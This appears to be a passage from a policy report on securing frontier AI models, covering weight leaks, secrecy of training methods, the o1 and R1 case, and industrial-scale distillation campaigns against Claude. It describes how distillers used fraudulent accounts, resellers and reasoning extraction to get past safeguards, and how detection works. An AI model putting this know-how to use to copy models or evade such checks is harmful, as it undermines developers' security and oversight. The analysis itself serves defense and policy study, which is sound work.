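In the first case, a company that eliminates its risk, at enormous cost, lowers the total risk by only seven percentage points. In the second, halving the risk at the careless company lowers the total more than eliminating it at the other four. It would probably also be cheaper, since the early improvements are mostly ordinary measures that the company should have taken anyway.

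The assumption that leaks are independent is doubtful, because the companies buy from the same chipmakers and cloud providers, hire from one another and use much of the same software. Hacktron found the same family of image-processing flaws on OpenAI's forum and at Salesforce, a large business software company. If every leak depended on one shared flaw, the chance of at least one leak would be only 10%, but all five models would leak together. Deterrence could also affect all five at once, since a state that fears retaliation may leave every American company alone.

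Attackers also choose their targets. A state that needs only one good model can stop once it has stolen one. If that meant two companies never leaked in the same year, the five 10% risks would add up to a 50% chance of a leak each year. The state can also start with whichever company looks easiest, and if it succeeds there, it never attacks the one with the best defenses. Better security at the best-defended company may then do little more than divert thieves to other companies. That still helps the company a lot, but it does much less to keep models from spreading.

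How much a leak matters depends on how good the stolen model is. Suppose a careful American developer is ten months ahead of its Chinese rivals and two months ahead of its nearest American competitor. If a Chinese developer steals the competitor's model, the careful developer's lead over China falls from ten months to two. If the competitor had been nine months behind, the theft would have shortened the lead by only one month. So the careful developer should worry most about competitors close to the frontier, which are also under the most pressure to put speed first. AsiaOne quotes Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, as saying that leaders of AI companies think they can't give up speed for security, even to keep out the country's greatest adversaries.

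Once a competitor's model has leaked, the careful company has few good options, because nobody can recall a copied file. It could win back its lead by quickly training a better model, but then it would have to give up its slowdown. It could also use its own model to help others repair their software before the thief attacks it, which might prevent a lot of damage but wouldn't restore the lead. Preventing the leak makes far more sense, but that requires improving security at a company it doesn't control.

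### What a careful company can do about a careless one

Information is the easiest help for one company to offer another. A company that discovers a break-in, a fake job applicant or a flaw in widely used software can warn the others, who may be facing the same attackers. Hacktron told Discourse as well as OpenAI about its findings, which gave Discourse a chance to protect its other customers. But companies are reluctant to tell competitors about their failures, and a report detailed enough to be useful may also help an attacker. Sharing works best if companies agree in advance on who will receive the reports and what they may do with them.

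A company can also repair the software its competitors depend on without their consent. In April 2026, Anthropic gave more than forty companies access to Mythos so they could look for flaws in critical software. Each repair protects everyone who installs it, including careless competitors, but not everyone installs repairs promptly. In the Hacktron case, the image-processing flaw already had a fix, and Discourse had gone about a year without installing it.

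With common standards, each company would know what the others expect of it. RAND's security levels already give companies a shared vocabulary, and the draft SL5 standard turns some of it into detailed requirements. If several companies adopted a standard together, none would have to pay for stronger security while its competitors carried on as before. But if the standard is voluntary, the least careful company may not sign it, and companies that want to avoid the expense may weaken it until everybody can meet it easily.

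An outside audit can show whether a company follows the standard. Hacktron's work was a small, unplanned audit of OpenAI, and it found something OpenAI's own staff had missed. A serious audit would go further than a bug bounty by examining staff vetting, suppliers, physical security and access to weights, and by trying to steal a harmless dummy file. The auditors could tell the other companies only whether the company had passed, since the full results would show thieves how to get in. A pass wouldn't prove that a model is safe from a state, because the auditors would be unlikely to have a state's resources or secret techniques. But an audit would probably catch the kind of carelessness that adds most to the total in the table.

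A competitor can refuse an audit, but the careful company has some leverage if it controls something the competitor wants. Cloud providers and chip suppliers could write security requirements into their contracts, and business customers could refuse to buy from a company that hasn't passed an audit. A developer could also agree to a joint slowdown only if the others pass audits, since there's little point in holding back a model if a similar one is about to leak from a competitor.

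Binding rules are the only one of these measures that would reach a company unwilling to take part. A government could set minimum security standards for models above some threshold of ability, send inspectors and penalise companies that fail. A careful company can publicly support such rules and offer its own experience as evidence that they are workable. It also has a commercial reason to do so, because the rules would make its competitors bear costs that it already pays. Competitors and legislators may suspect that this is its main reason, so it helps if outside experts write the technical requirements.

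The American government doesn't currently seem eager to take on this role. IANS reports that the Trump administration has disbanded a strike force that the Justice and Commerce departments had set up against technology theft. Military investigators say they are helping companies guard against foreign spies, but some executives told DiMolfetta that the help is often one-sided (*Nvidia spying allegations test Washington's defenses against tech espionage*, 2026). Without competent inspectors, a rule might produce little except paperwork.

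An American rule would not cover foreign developers, but that matters less as long as the models most worth stealing belong to a handful of American-owned companies. All five developers whose frameworks differ so much are in that group, so one government could in principle hold them to the same standard.

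## Can the methods behind a model be kept secret?

A rival that learns how a company trained its model can train a similar one, so the company can lose its lead even if it keeps its weights secure. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's work on weights to cover this problem. Some of the algorithmic insights it considers are used in the first stage of training, such as the transformer, the network design behind most current language models. Others are used after that stage, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains it towards the ones they prefer. Still others make a finished model faster or improve its answers.

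Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models about every eight months. At that rate, a rival that steals methods eight months ahead of its own gains as much as if it had doubled its chips, and one that steals methods two years ahead gains as much as if it had eight times as many. A thief with hardly any chips gains little, but could sell the methods to someone who has them.

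During a pause, a rival that stole a developer's weights would only catch up to where the developer stopped, but a rival with the developer's methods and enough chips could build more capable models.

### Why a method is harder to guard than a file

A company can keep its weights on a few servers and forbid copies on laptops, but it can't confine a method this way because researchers need the method to do their work. They write it into code and design documents, discuss it in chat, present it to executives and remember it when they go home. Limiting outgoing data doesn't help either, because a one-terabyte model is over 300 million times the size of a page of text.

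A complete training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines of code, too many for anyone to memorise, but the most important ideas can be much shorter. Participants in RAND's workshop thought that something as valuable as the transformer's central idea could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Knowing what a competitor tried without success is also useful, and even easier to pass on.

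Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, was more hopeful in Situational Awareness, his 2024 essay series. People at quantitative trading firms had told him that an hour's conversation with a competitor could wipe out their firm's advantage, yet these firms keep their secrets. He thought that only dozens of people at an AI company needed the details of a given breakthrough, even if many more knew the basic idea, and that the company could vet and monitor those few closely. His argument seems right about the details but is less reassuring about the basic idea, which may be most of what a capable rival needs.

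### Five levels of secrecy

RAND's insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) use the same five classes of attacker as its security levels for model weights. They add to weight security rather than replace it, partly because someone with the weights can work out some of the methods. The main tool is compartmentalization, or dividing research into separate areas and letting people see only what their work requires.

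Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a researcher who chooses training data and wants to know how the efficiency of another team's secret training recipe depends on the data.

| Level | Rule inside the company | How she gets her answer |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Any employee who logs in can read internal research | She opens the other team's files and reads the whole recipe |
| ISL2 | Teams share sensitive work only with those who need it | Her manager asks the team's leader, who sends a summary |
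| ISL3 | Formal compartments with codenames, separate confidentiality agreements and monitoring | An authorised colleague writes a summary without the recipe, and the system logs the transfer |
| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys for each compartment | Two people approve the summary, and her copy carries a hidden mark that identifies her |
| ISL5 | Separate shielded buildings, with no network between them | She doesn't know who works on the recipe; a security officer checks the summary and staff carry it over by hand |

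The 20 experts RAND consulted worried most about people. RAND lists 44 ways to obtain a secret method, 38 of them from its earlier report on model weights. The six new ones include reading a screen over someone's shoulder, watching an office from outside, drawing a researcher out in conversation and getting information from former employees. The experts judged that even amateurs could use several of the 44, because those rely on carelessness such as exposed passwords or badly configured systems. An AI coding assistant with access to the whole codebase may also reveal work to employees who aren't allowed to see it.

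ISL1 and ISL2 cost little, and many companies may already have most of these measures. At ISL3, staff can't use their own devices for research, and software monitors for unusual behaviour. At ISL4, the company reviews staff's publications and social media posts, restricts their foreign travel, asks them to report relationships and screens them as they leave. It would still have trouble detecting a planted spy, though dividing information into compartments would limit what one spy could take. At ISL5, the company requires security clearances or an equivalent check, forbids remote work, provides on-site housing and bars anyone from working in two of the most sensitive compartments at once.

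Hiring would become harder well before a company reached ISL5, since researchers could join a competitor with fewer rules. ISL5 would add the slow clearances that Thiergart warned about. Researchers who stayed would find it harder to combine ideas from different teams, which is often how new methods arise. RAND's experts mostly agreed that defending against states would require the strictest measures and that these would be burdensome, but they disagreed about whether any company's methods were worth the disruption.

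A company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its methods only at ISL2, an option RAND mentions. This seems the most realistic combination for a company that wants to keep doing research, but the company would have to accept that a determined state will probably learn its methods.

### What companies stopped publishing

For a long time, AI companies published their methods, so rivals didn't need to steal them. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and their competitors built on it. But in March 2023, OpenAI left GPT-4's size, design, data and training method out of its technical report on the model, citing competition and safety. By 2024, Aschenbrenner wrote, the leading companies had stopped publishing their advances. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months.

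The leading companies still publish test results and a good deal of safety research, but they keep most details of how they build their best models secret. A method won't stay secret, though, if the second company to find it publishes it. Chinese developers of open-weight models often describe their training in detail, so a leading company's methods may stay secret only until one of those developers catches up.

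Keeping methods secret harms safety, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a good example. Christiano, Amodei and colleagues published an early version in 2017, and the method later made language models more useful and easier to steer. As Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, a rival who had obtained it before publication could have improved every model it trained from then on. A company that discovered something similar today would have strong commercial reasons to withhold it. Outside researchers could then study its faults, such as the tendency of models trained this way to flatter their users, only by testing finished models and guessing at the cause. Other developers might repeat the same mistakes.

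A company could share a sensitive method with outside evaluators or competitors' safety teams under confidentiality agreements, but each additional reader could leak it. A slowdown makes the choice between sharing and secrecy harder, because it is meant to give safety researchers time, and they would use that time better if they could see one another's work.

### Staff who leave and staff who steal

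An employee who changes jobs leaves with years of experience, including knowledge of what failed. Trade-secret law forbids sharing the former employer's confidential methods, but nobody can prove whether a researcher's good guess came from remembering them. Trading firms often put departing staff on long paid leave until their knowledge is out of date. AI companies in California have less power to do this because state law voids most agreements not to work for a competitor. RAND recommends strict exit procedures and a separate confidentiality agreement for each compartment of restricted information. These measures make employees more careful, but they still remember what they learned.

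Aschenbrenner imagined a Chinese laboratory offering $100 million to someone who knew all the secrets. A year later, Sam Altman said that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of that size, so an ordinary competitor can also make such an offer. A slowdown might lead more staff to change companies, because the researchers who dislike it most would have a reason to join one that is still racing.

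Deliberate theft is rarer. The best-documented case is Linwei Ding, the Google engineer whose 500-odd documents were mentioned earlier. According to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), he copied over two thousand pages from Google's network to his personal cloud account from May 2022 to April 2023. While still at Google, he founded an AI company in Shanghai. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* reports that 105 of the documents were trade secrets about how Google builds and organises chips into supercomputers for training language models. Ding told investors he was one of ten people in the world who could replicate the technology.

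The authorities arrested Ding in March 2024, and in January 2026 a jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that in August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions because he found too little evidence that Ding had meant to benefit the Chinese government or known that he would. Chhabria called the thefts "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. In September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026).

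ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is appealing to restore the espionage convictions, and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing his remaining convictions. In October, the State Department imposed sanctions on his company, a start-up programme that had invested in it, and three related entities. China's commerce ministry replied that the country's progress in AI has nothing to do with stolen secrets.

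If Ding, an unskilled thief, could keep copying for about a year, a trained one could presumably do better. His sentence is a weak deterrent for anyone hoping to build a valuable company on stolen methods. The sanctions may matter more, since they can reach investors in China whom an American court can't. But Ding mostly took information about hardware and the software that runs it, so his company would still have needed the chips and a method for training the models.

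### Why it helps to know that something works

Even perfect secrecy wouldn't stop a rival from finding a method independently. Researchers at different companies read the same papers, use similar hardware and run into the same problems, so they often try similar solutions. An announcement makes independent discovery easier, even if it reveals no details.

Suppose a research manager gives an idea a 10% chance of working. Her team spends three months on an attempt that would have a 50% chance of succeeding if the idea were sound, and it fails. She should now give the idea about a 5% chance, and will probably drop it. If she knew that a competitor had made it work, she would conclude that her team had done something wrong and tell them to try again, and she would find it easier to get funding for another attempt.

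A company therefore keeps more of its lead by hiding that a method exists than by hiding how it works. Physicists did this with some success in 1940. Leo Szilard, whose campaign for secrecy is recounted in Situational Awareness, helped persuade colleagues not to publish Enrico Fermi's finding that graphite could work in a nuclear reactor. German physicists concluded that graphite was unsuitable and relied on scarce heavy water, although historians disagree about how much this delayed them. An AI company that sells its models can rarely hide that a method exists. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give reasoning models as an example of an idea that outsiders can easily notice in the product and work out.

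### From o1 to R1

OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first well-known reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. The company said it had taught o1 to reason at length before answering by using large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good results. OpenAI published charts showing that o1 did better with more of this training and with more time to reason. It didn't disclose the learning algorithm, the data or how it rewarded the model, and it showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

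DeepSeek already had much of what it needed. Reinforcement learning was decades old, and researchers had shown by 2022 that language models solve more problems when they write out the steps. In February 2024, DeepSeek published an efficient reinforcement-learning algorithm, GRPO, and used it to train a model in mathematics. By December it also had a strong base model, DeepSeek-V3.

DeepSeek still had to find out what to reward. Many outsiders guessed that OpenAI was grading each step of the reasoning, or searching through a tree of possible steps as chess programs do. DeepSeek tried both and reported that it couldn't get either to work well at scale. It succeeded with a simpler method, giving the model problems with checkable answers and rewarding it for getting the final answer right and setting it out in the required format. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, this raised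 the base model's score from 15.6% to 71%. The resulting model's output was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek started again with several thousand worked examples and added further rounds of training. The finished model, R1, scored 79.8%, against 79.2% for OpenAI's o1.

DeepSeek put a preview online 69 days after OpenAI's announcement. It released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after the announcement, along with the weights and a paper explaining the method. The same day, Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, described a reasoning model it had trained in a broadly similar way.

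OpenAI's advantage lasted 130 days after the announcement, but DeepSeek's research may have taken longer, since it could have started before September. OpenAI has also accused DeepSeek of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek was already an experienced company. It reported spending $5.6 million on the final training run for V3, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite analysts who put its total hardware spending at well over $500 million. A less experienced company would probably have needed more than four months, even with the same hints.

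OpenAI may have been ahead for longer before it announced o1 than afterward. Press reports traced o1 back to an internal project called Q*, which Reuters had described in November 2023, ten months before the preview. But once DeepSeek published its method, others reproduced it almost immediately. Within days, a group at Berkeley had replicated the basic effect for about $30 in a small model that played a number game. That was far easier than building R1, but it shows how much of the difficulty had been in finding the method.

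### The cryptography that two companies withheld

A newer case involves discoveries made with AI rather than methods for building it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two attacks on cryptographic algorithms that its researchers found using Claude Mythos. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and the other targets a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so the company had little reason to keep them secret.

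The next findings were more dangerous. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say there is no immediate threat to the public. They reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and are withholding the methods and the exact dates of discovery.

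The two competing companies don't say whether they found the same weaknesses, but they reached the same kind of result separately within a few months, as we would expect if such discoveries depend mainly on how good the models are. Neither company could have kept this kind of discovery to itself by guarding its findings. A third developer whose models reach the same level could repeat it without stealing anything.

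Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer and Turing Award winner, had made a similar argument the day before in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026). She writes that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of AI laboratories. She supports careful disclosure, so that people have time to repair their systems, but opposes slowing the research itself, since adversaries could make the same discoveries anyway. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and the two AI companies that cite her also want to continue their research. Her point about borders doesn't depend on those interests, and the separate discoveries support it. But she doesn't establish how soon an adversary would make the same discoveries, and even a few months' delay could be valuable.

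A week before the announcement, *Cryptography in the Age of AI* (Cook, 2026) had already mentioned speculation that AI companies were withholding cryptographic results too dangerous to publish. The companies then confirmed that such results exist, that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, and that the US government's new post-quantum standards don't share them. A rival now has a better idea of where to look and a good reason to keep trying after early failures. The companies could hardly have disclosed less, because they and the government want everyone to switch to the new standards quickly.

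The switch also limits how long the withheld attacks must stay secret. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, and the attacks will be much less useful once everyone else has moved too. The secrecy will have succeeded if no outsider finds or uses them before then.

There is no such repair for a training method. A developer that withholds one to protect its lead needs it to stay secret for as long as the developer wants to go slowly. OpenAI's experience with o1 suggests that the secret may last only a few months once capable rivals know what is possible. The developer could gain more time by not announcing the breakthrough, but then it would have trouble explaining to its investors, the government or other companies why it was slowing down and why those companies should too.

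## How much of a model can a rival copy by querying it?

A rival without a model's weights or the methods behind it can still pay to use the model, save the answers and train its own model on them. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of doing this. The technique, called distillation, is routine within AI companies, which use it to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. American companies object when foreign competitors secretly do it to them, and in 2026 they began publishing figures on how often this happens.

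### How distillation works

The rival needs a student, a pre-trained model of its own. It chooses prompts that cover the abilities it wants the student to gain. To improve the student's programming, for example, it might collect many thousands of programming tasks. It sends these to the teacher and throws out the bad answers, such as code that fails its tests. Then it trains the student to make the remaining answers more likely.

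A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it gives a probability to every token that could come next. If *x* is a prompt and the teacher's answer consists of the tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, the training loss for that answer is

*L*(θ) = −Σₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁; θ)

Here θ stands for the student's weights, and *p* is the probability the student gives to the teacher's next token, given the prompt and everything the teacher has written so far. A token the student gave a 10% probability adds 2.3 to the loss, while one it gave 50% adds 0.7. Training lowers the total over all the answers.

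Pre-training uses the same loss on ordinary text, but reinforcement learning works differently and can be much slower when a problem is hard for the student. A student that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts may need about a thousand attempts before it has a success to learn from. A teacher's worked solution provides one immediately, and the student can learn from every token in it.

A developer that distils its own model can also see the probability the teacher gave to every possible token, and can train the student to match those probabilities. A customer usually sees only the token the teacher chose. Training on the chosen tokens with the loss above pushes the student towards the same probabilities, but it takes more answers than training on the probabilities directly.

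The teacher model can also grade the student model's work. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, which gave DeepSeek a reward signal for its own reinforcement learning. A student trained on grades can find answers the teacher never wrote, and might eventually outperform the teacher, since recognising a good answer is often easier than writing one.

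### What the student picks up

DeepSeek's paper on R1 compares two ways of improving the reasoning of an open-weight Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters. Large-scale reinforcement learning brought the model to 47% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. Training it instead on about 800,000 examples that DeepSeek had prepared with R1 brought it to 72.6% and took far less computing.

A student model with a weak base may only learn to sound like its teacher. Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley found this when they trained small models on ChatGPT's answers for *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). Human raters liked the students' answers because they copied ChatGPT's confident style, but the students improved little on tasks that their training examples didn't cover. Starting from a better base model helped more than adding examples.

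More recent student models seem to gain more. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) mentions experiments in which distillation significantly improved programming, data analysis, logical reasoning and tool use, with fewer exchanges than Anthropic's rivals had collected. The students could also become more capable in dangerous parts of biology and hacking even when the examples contained little about either, because better general reasoning helps with nearly everything. Anthropic gives no test scores for these students, so outsiders can't tell how close they came to Claude.

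Claude's safeguards did not carry over. This is unsurprising, because a company can leave refusals out of its training examples, and some of the protections are separate programs that run alongside the model and don't appear in its answers. The student's developer also doesn't get the teacher's weights or training method, so it has to do its own research to get much further than the teacher.

In an April memo, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that distilled models don't reproduce the full abilities of the originals, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that he also thinks they can appear to match American models at a fraction of the cost. Both claims could be true, since a distilled model may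 do about as well as the original on popular tests and much worse on unusual work.

The most valuable thing to copy is usually the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. If the answer to a mathematics problem is 204, a student model that sees only the answer gets a token or two to learn from, and may memorise it. The reasoning can run to thousands of tokens and shows how the teacher model chose an approach, noticed a mistake and started again. The student can use these methods on other problems. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore give customers a summary instead of the full reasoning.

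### The campaigns of 2026

Anthropic published its first detailed figures on 23 February, saying that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had made over 16 million exchanges with Claude (each a request and its reply) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax made most of the exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

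In a letter to two senators dated 10 June, Anthropic accused people affiliated with Alibaba of a larger campaign. AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026), a Reuters story, puts it at more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. By September, Anthropic had counted over 151 million exchanges by Alibaba from May to July. The two periods overlap, so the figures can't be added together. The daily average rose from about 640,000 exchanges in the first count to about 1.6 million in the second, with a peak of nearly 3 million.

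The US government made its own accusations that month in a joint advisory from three security agencies, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). It names six companies, and Anthropic's September report names seven:

| Company | Exchanges in Anthropic's February account | Exchanges in Anthropic's September report | Named in the agencies' advisory |
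|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million, May to July | Yes |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July | Yes |
| MiniMax | 13 million | Named without a count | Yes |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | Not named | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July | Yes |
| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000, 20 days in March and April | No |
| SenseTime | Not named | Named without a count | No |
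| StepFun | Not named | Not named | Yes |

The lists don't necessarily conflict. Anthropic's September report covers attacks on Claude since February, while the agencies' list goes back to late 2024 and also includes attacks on OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. StepFun, for instance, allegedly used several versions of both Claude and GPT in late 2025 and early 2026. The agencies also say the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns, which is a weaker claim than saying it ordered them.

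Anthropic attributes the campaigns to particular companies with high confidence, based on account records, network addresses and, in some cases, what other companies saw on their own systems. Outsiders can't see most of that evidence. The counts also include some exchanges that didn't serve as examples for a student model to imitate. Zhipu allegedly used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected, and Alibaba had Claude help with its research software. According to Anthropic, Moonshot passed some customers' requests to Claude, presented the replies as coming from its own model, Kimi, and saved at least some of them for training.

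That last practice would have sent private data to a foreign company without the customers' knowledge. Anthropic says the requests it received from Chinese companies included names, email addresses and material from a user probably linked to the Chinese military. So Chinese users also have some reason to object to this kind of distillation.

### Three hundred billion tokens

Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to about 300 billion tokens if they averaged 2,000 tokens of useful text each. That would be about 2% of the 14.8 trillion tokens DeepSeek used to pre-train V3, or 0.8% of the roughly 36 trillion Alibaba used to pre-train its Qwen3 models. The average length is a guess. At 500 tokens per exchange, the total would be 75 billion, and at 10,000 it would be 1.5 trillion, or about 4% of the Qwen3 pre-training data.

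Text of this kind can't replace pre-training, where a model learns most of its facts and its general command of language, but this is a very large amount for post-training. Alibaba's exchanges outnumber DeepSeek's 800,000 examples by almost 190 to one, although many of the exchanges may be near-duplicates or small steps in the same long task.

It would also be cheap. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, 300 billion tokens cost $7.5 million. Lawfare reports that Chinese users can buy access to Claude from unofficial resellers at discounts of 70 to 90 percent, and the largest discounts could bring the cost below $1 million. Few research teams could produce that many expert answers for that price.

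Anthropic argues that distillation on this scale requires advanced chips and so strengthens the case for restricting chip exports to China. This seems only partly right. A company needs many chips to pre-train a good student model and run reinforcement learning on it. But training a model once on 300 billion tokens takes about 2% of the computing needed to pre-train the same model on DeepSeek's corpus. A developer that already has a good base model could easily supply the extra computing, so chip controls probably limit Chinese companies' ability to build their own models more than their ability to copy others.

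### How much of China's progress does this explain?

The three agencies make the strongest claim, calling distillation the "core—not merely a supplement" of the six companies' development strategy. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. They say distillation has greatly shortened development times and cut costs, and they call DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data DeepSeek obtained by distillation. Anthropic was more cautious in February, saying that these companies' progress depended "in significant part" on abilities extracted from American models.

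But the scale of a campaign shows how much a company wanted the data, and is much weaker evidence of how far the data advanced its models. The agencies' account of DeepSeek is a reason for caution. It lists twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the following January, before most of those twelve existed. Claude 3.7 came out in February 2025, GPT-5 in August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, after the period the agencies give. These models could have contributed only to DeepSeek's later updates of V3 and R1. The list also leaves out o1, whose mathematics score R1 matched.

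So DeepSeek may well have distilled American models heavily in 2025, but the list does little to explain its most famous success. The agencies make a more direct case about Moonshot, which they say extracted a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's strongest publicly available models, to train Kimi K3, released in July 2026. But the list of Moonshot's teacher models also includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

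The Chinese government rejects the accusations. In an earlier statement about Kimi K3, the commerce ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models at all, and also argued that the practice is widespread in both countries. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated the statement as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*. The ministry's reply to the September advisory, reported in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), focused on the second argument. The ministry said that distillation is a neutral and common technique, that the accusations are groundless, and that some American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models. It also promised countermeasures if the United States uses the accusations as a pretext to act against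 Chinese AI companies.

The ministry has a point about double standards where American companies distil Chinese models. But many of those models are open-weight, and their developers invite others to use them, whereas Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China and forbids distilling it. The ministry didn't address the fraudulent accounts in its reply.

Alibaba did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the June letter. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, who used to head a research institute at SenseTime, as saying that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" to keep its monopoly. Three months later, Anthropic accused SenseTime too. Everyone quoted here has an interest in the answer, including Anthropic, which competes with these companies and has long supported export controls against China.

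Independent analysts haven't settled the question. In *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness* (Lambert, 2026), Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter on how developers train language models, and Jean-Stanislas Denain of the research group Epoch AI debate how much distillation explains. Lambert says they are both very uncertain about where AI is heading. They also discuss what job postings reveal about Chinese companies. The postings are useful evidence because they weren't written to make or answer an accusation.

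A proper test would compare two copies of the same base model, one trained on the harvested answers and the other on whatever the company would have used instead. Without answers from American models, a Chinese developer could distil its own larger models or other companies' open-weight ones, pay experts to write examples, or spend more on reinforcement learning. Distilling Claude helps the developer only as much as Claude's answers improve on the next best source, which could be much less than the harvested data contributes to the finished model.

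Distillation probably helps these companies a lot with post-training, especially with matching a new ability soon after an American company starts selling it. It doesn't explain how they built base models good enough to learn from Claude, or how DeepSeek developed the reinforcement learning method that others copied so quickly. Calling distillation the core of DeepSeek's or Moonshot's strategy is probably an exaggeration, since both have published useful research of their own.

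If so, a leader that stops releasing better models would also slow its followers. They could keep learning from its last release, but they would gain less from each further month of copying, unless another American company was still releasing better models.

### Why a model on sale is hard to protect

A seller's first defence is to check who its customers are. Anthropic asks some users whose accounts show signs of resale or of use from China to prove their identity, and bans those who don't. It has also tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which had been the easiest to get fraudulently. But Lawfare describes an unofficial market that also serves professors, students, programmers and hobbyists, and their money would keep the resellers in business even if every AI company stopped buying.

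Detection works better on groups of accounts than on single ones. An ordinary-looking request becomes suspicious when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations on it, all aimed at the same narrow ability. The NSA, CISA and FBI also advise companies to look for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage and for subscriptions with as much traffic as a large business would generate.

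Even a good detector will flag many innocent customers if distillers are rare. Suppose a company has 10 million accounts, of which 25,000 belong to distillers. A detector that catches 90% of the distillers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 22,500 distiller accounts and nearly 100,000 innocent ones, so more than four in five flagged accounts would be innocent. Anthropic therefore has good reason to try to trace suspicious traffic to a particular organisation before it takes broad action.

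Limits on each account's usage have a similar drawback. The campaign Anthropic reported in June averaged only about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a programmer working with an AI agent can easily exceed in a morning. A limit low enough to make much difference would drive away the customers who pay the most, although a looser one would still make the largest campaigns more expensive.

The upload limits discussed earlier don't help much either. As plain text, 300 billion tokens take up roughly 1.2 terabytes, slightly more than the model file in the earlier example. A company would notice a terabyte leaving its weight storage, but a terabyte of answers is harder to spot because the company sends answers to customers all day.

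Hiding the reasoning is probably more effective than blocking every exchange. If Anthropic had stopped 99% of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, the remaining 1.5 million would still have been nearly twice as many as the examples DeepSeek used in its experiment. Without the reasoning, each of those exchanges would have taught the student model less. Anthropic now also encrypts Claude's full reasoning and restricts how new accounts can edit the conversation around it. It acknowledges that some attempts to extract reasoning succeeded, though it rejected the vast majority in one large test by a rival. Even if the reasoning stays completely hidden, the final answers remain useful because a student model can practise on the same problems and check its results against those answers.

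The agencies also recommend subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers, so that the data is less useful for training. This could work well, since a distiller might not notice that some of its examples were slightly wrong, but the same errors could also go unnoticed by a hospital or an engineering firm mistakenly flagged as a distiller. Anthropic says it wants countermeasures that don't make Claude worse for legitimate customers, and it would need to be very sure of its detector before deliberately giving anyone a bad answer.

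One company's defences may also just send distillers to another company. Anthropic reports that Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills and gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff then switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model, which they judged less well protected.

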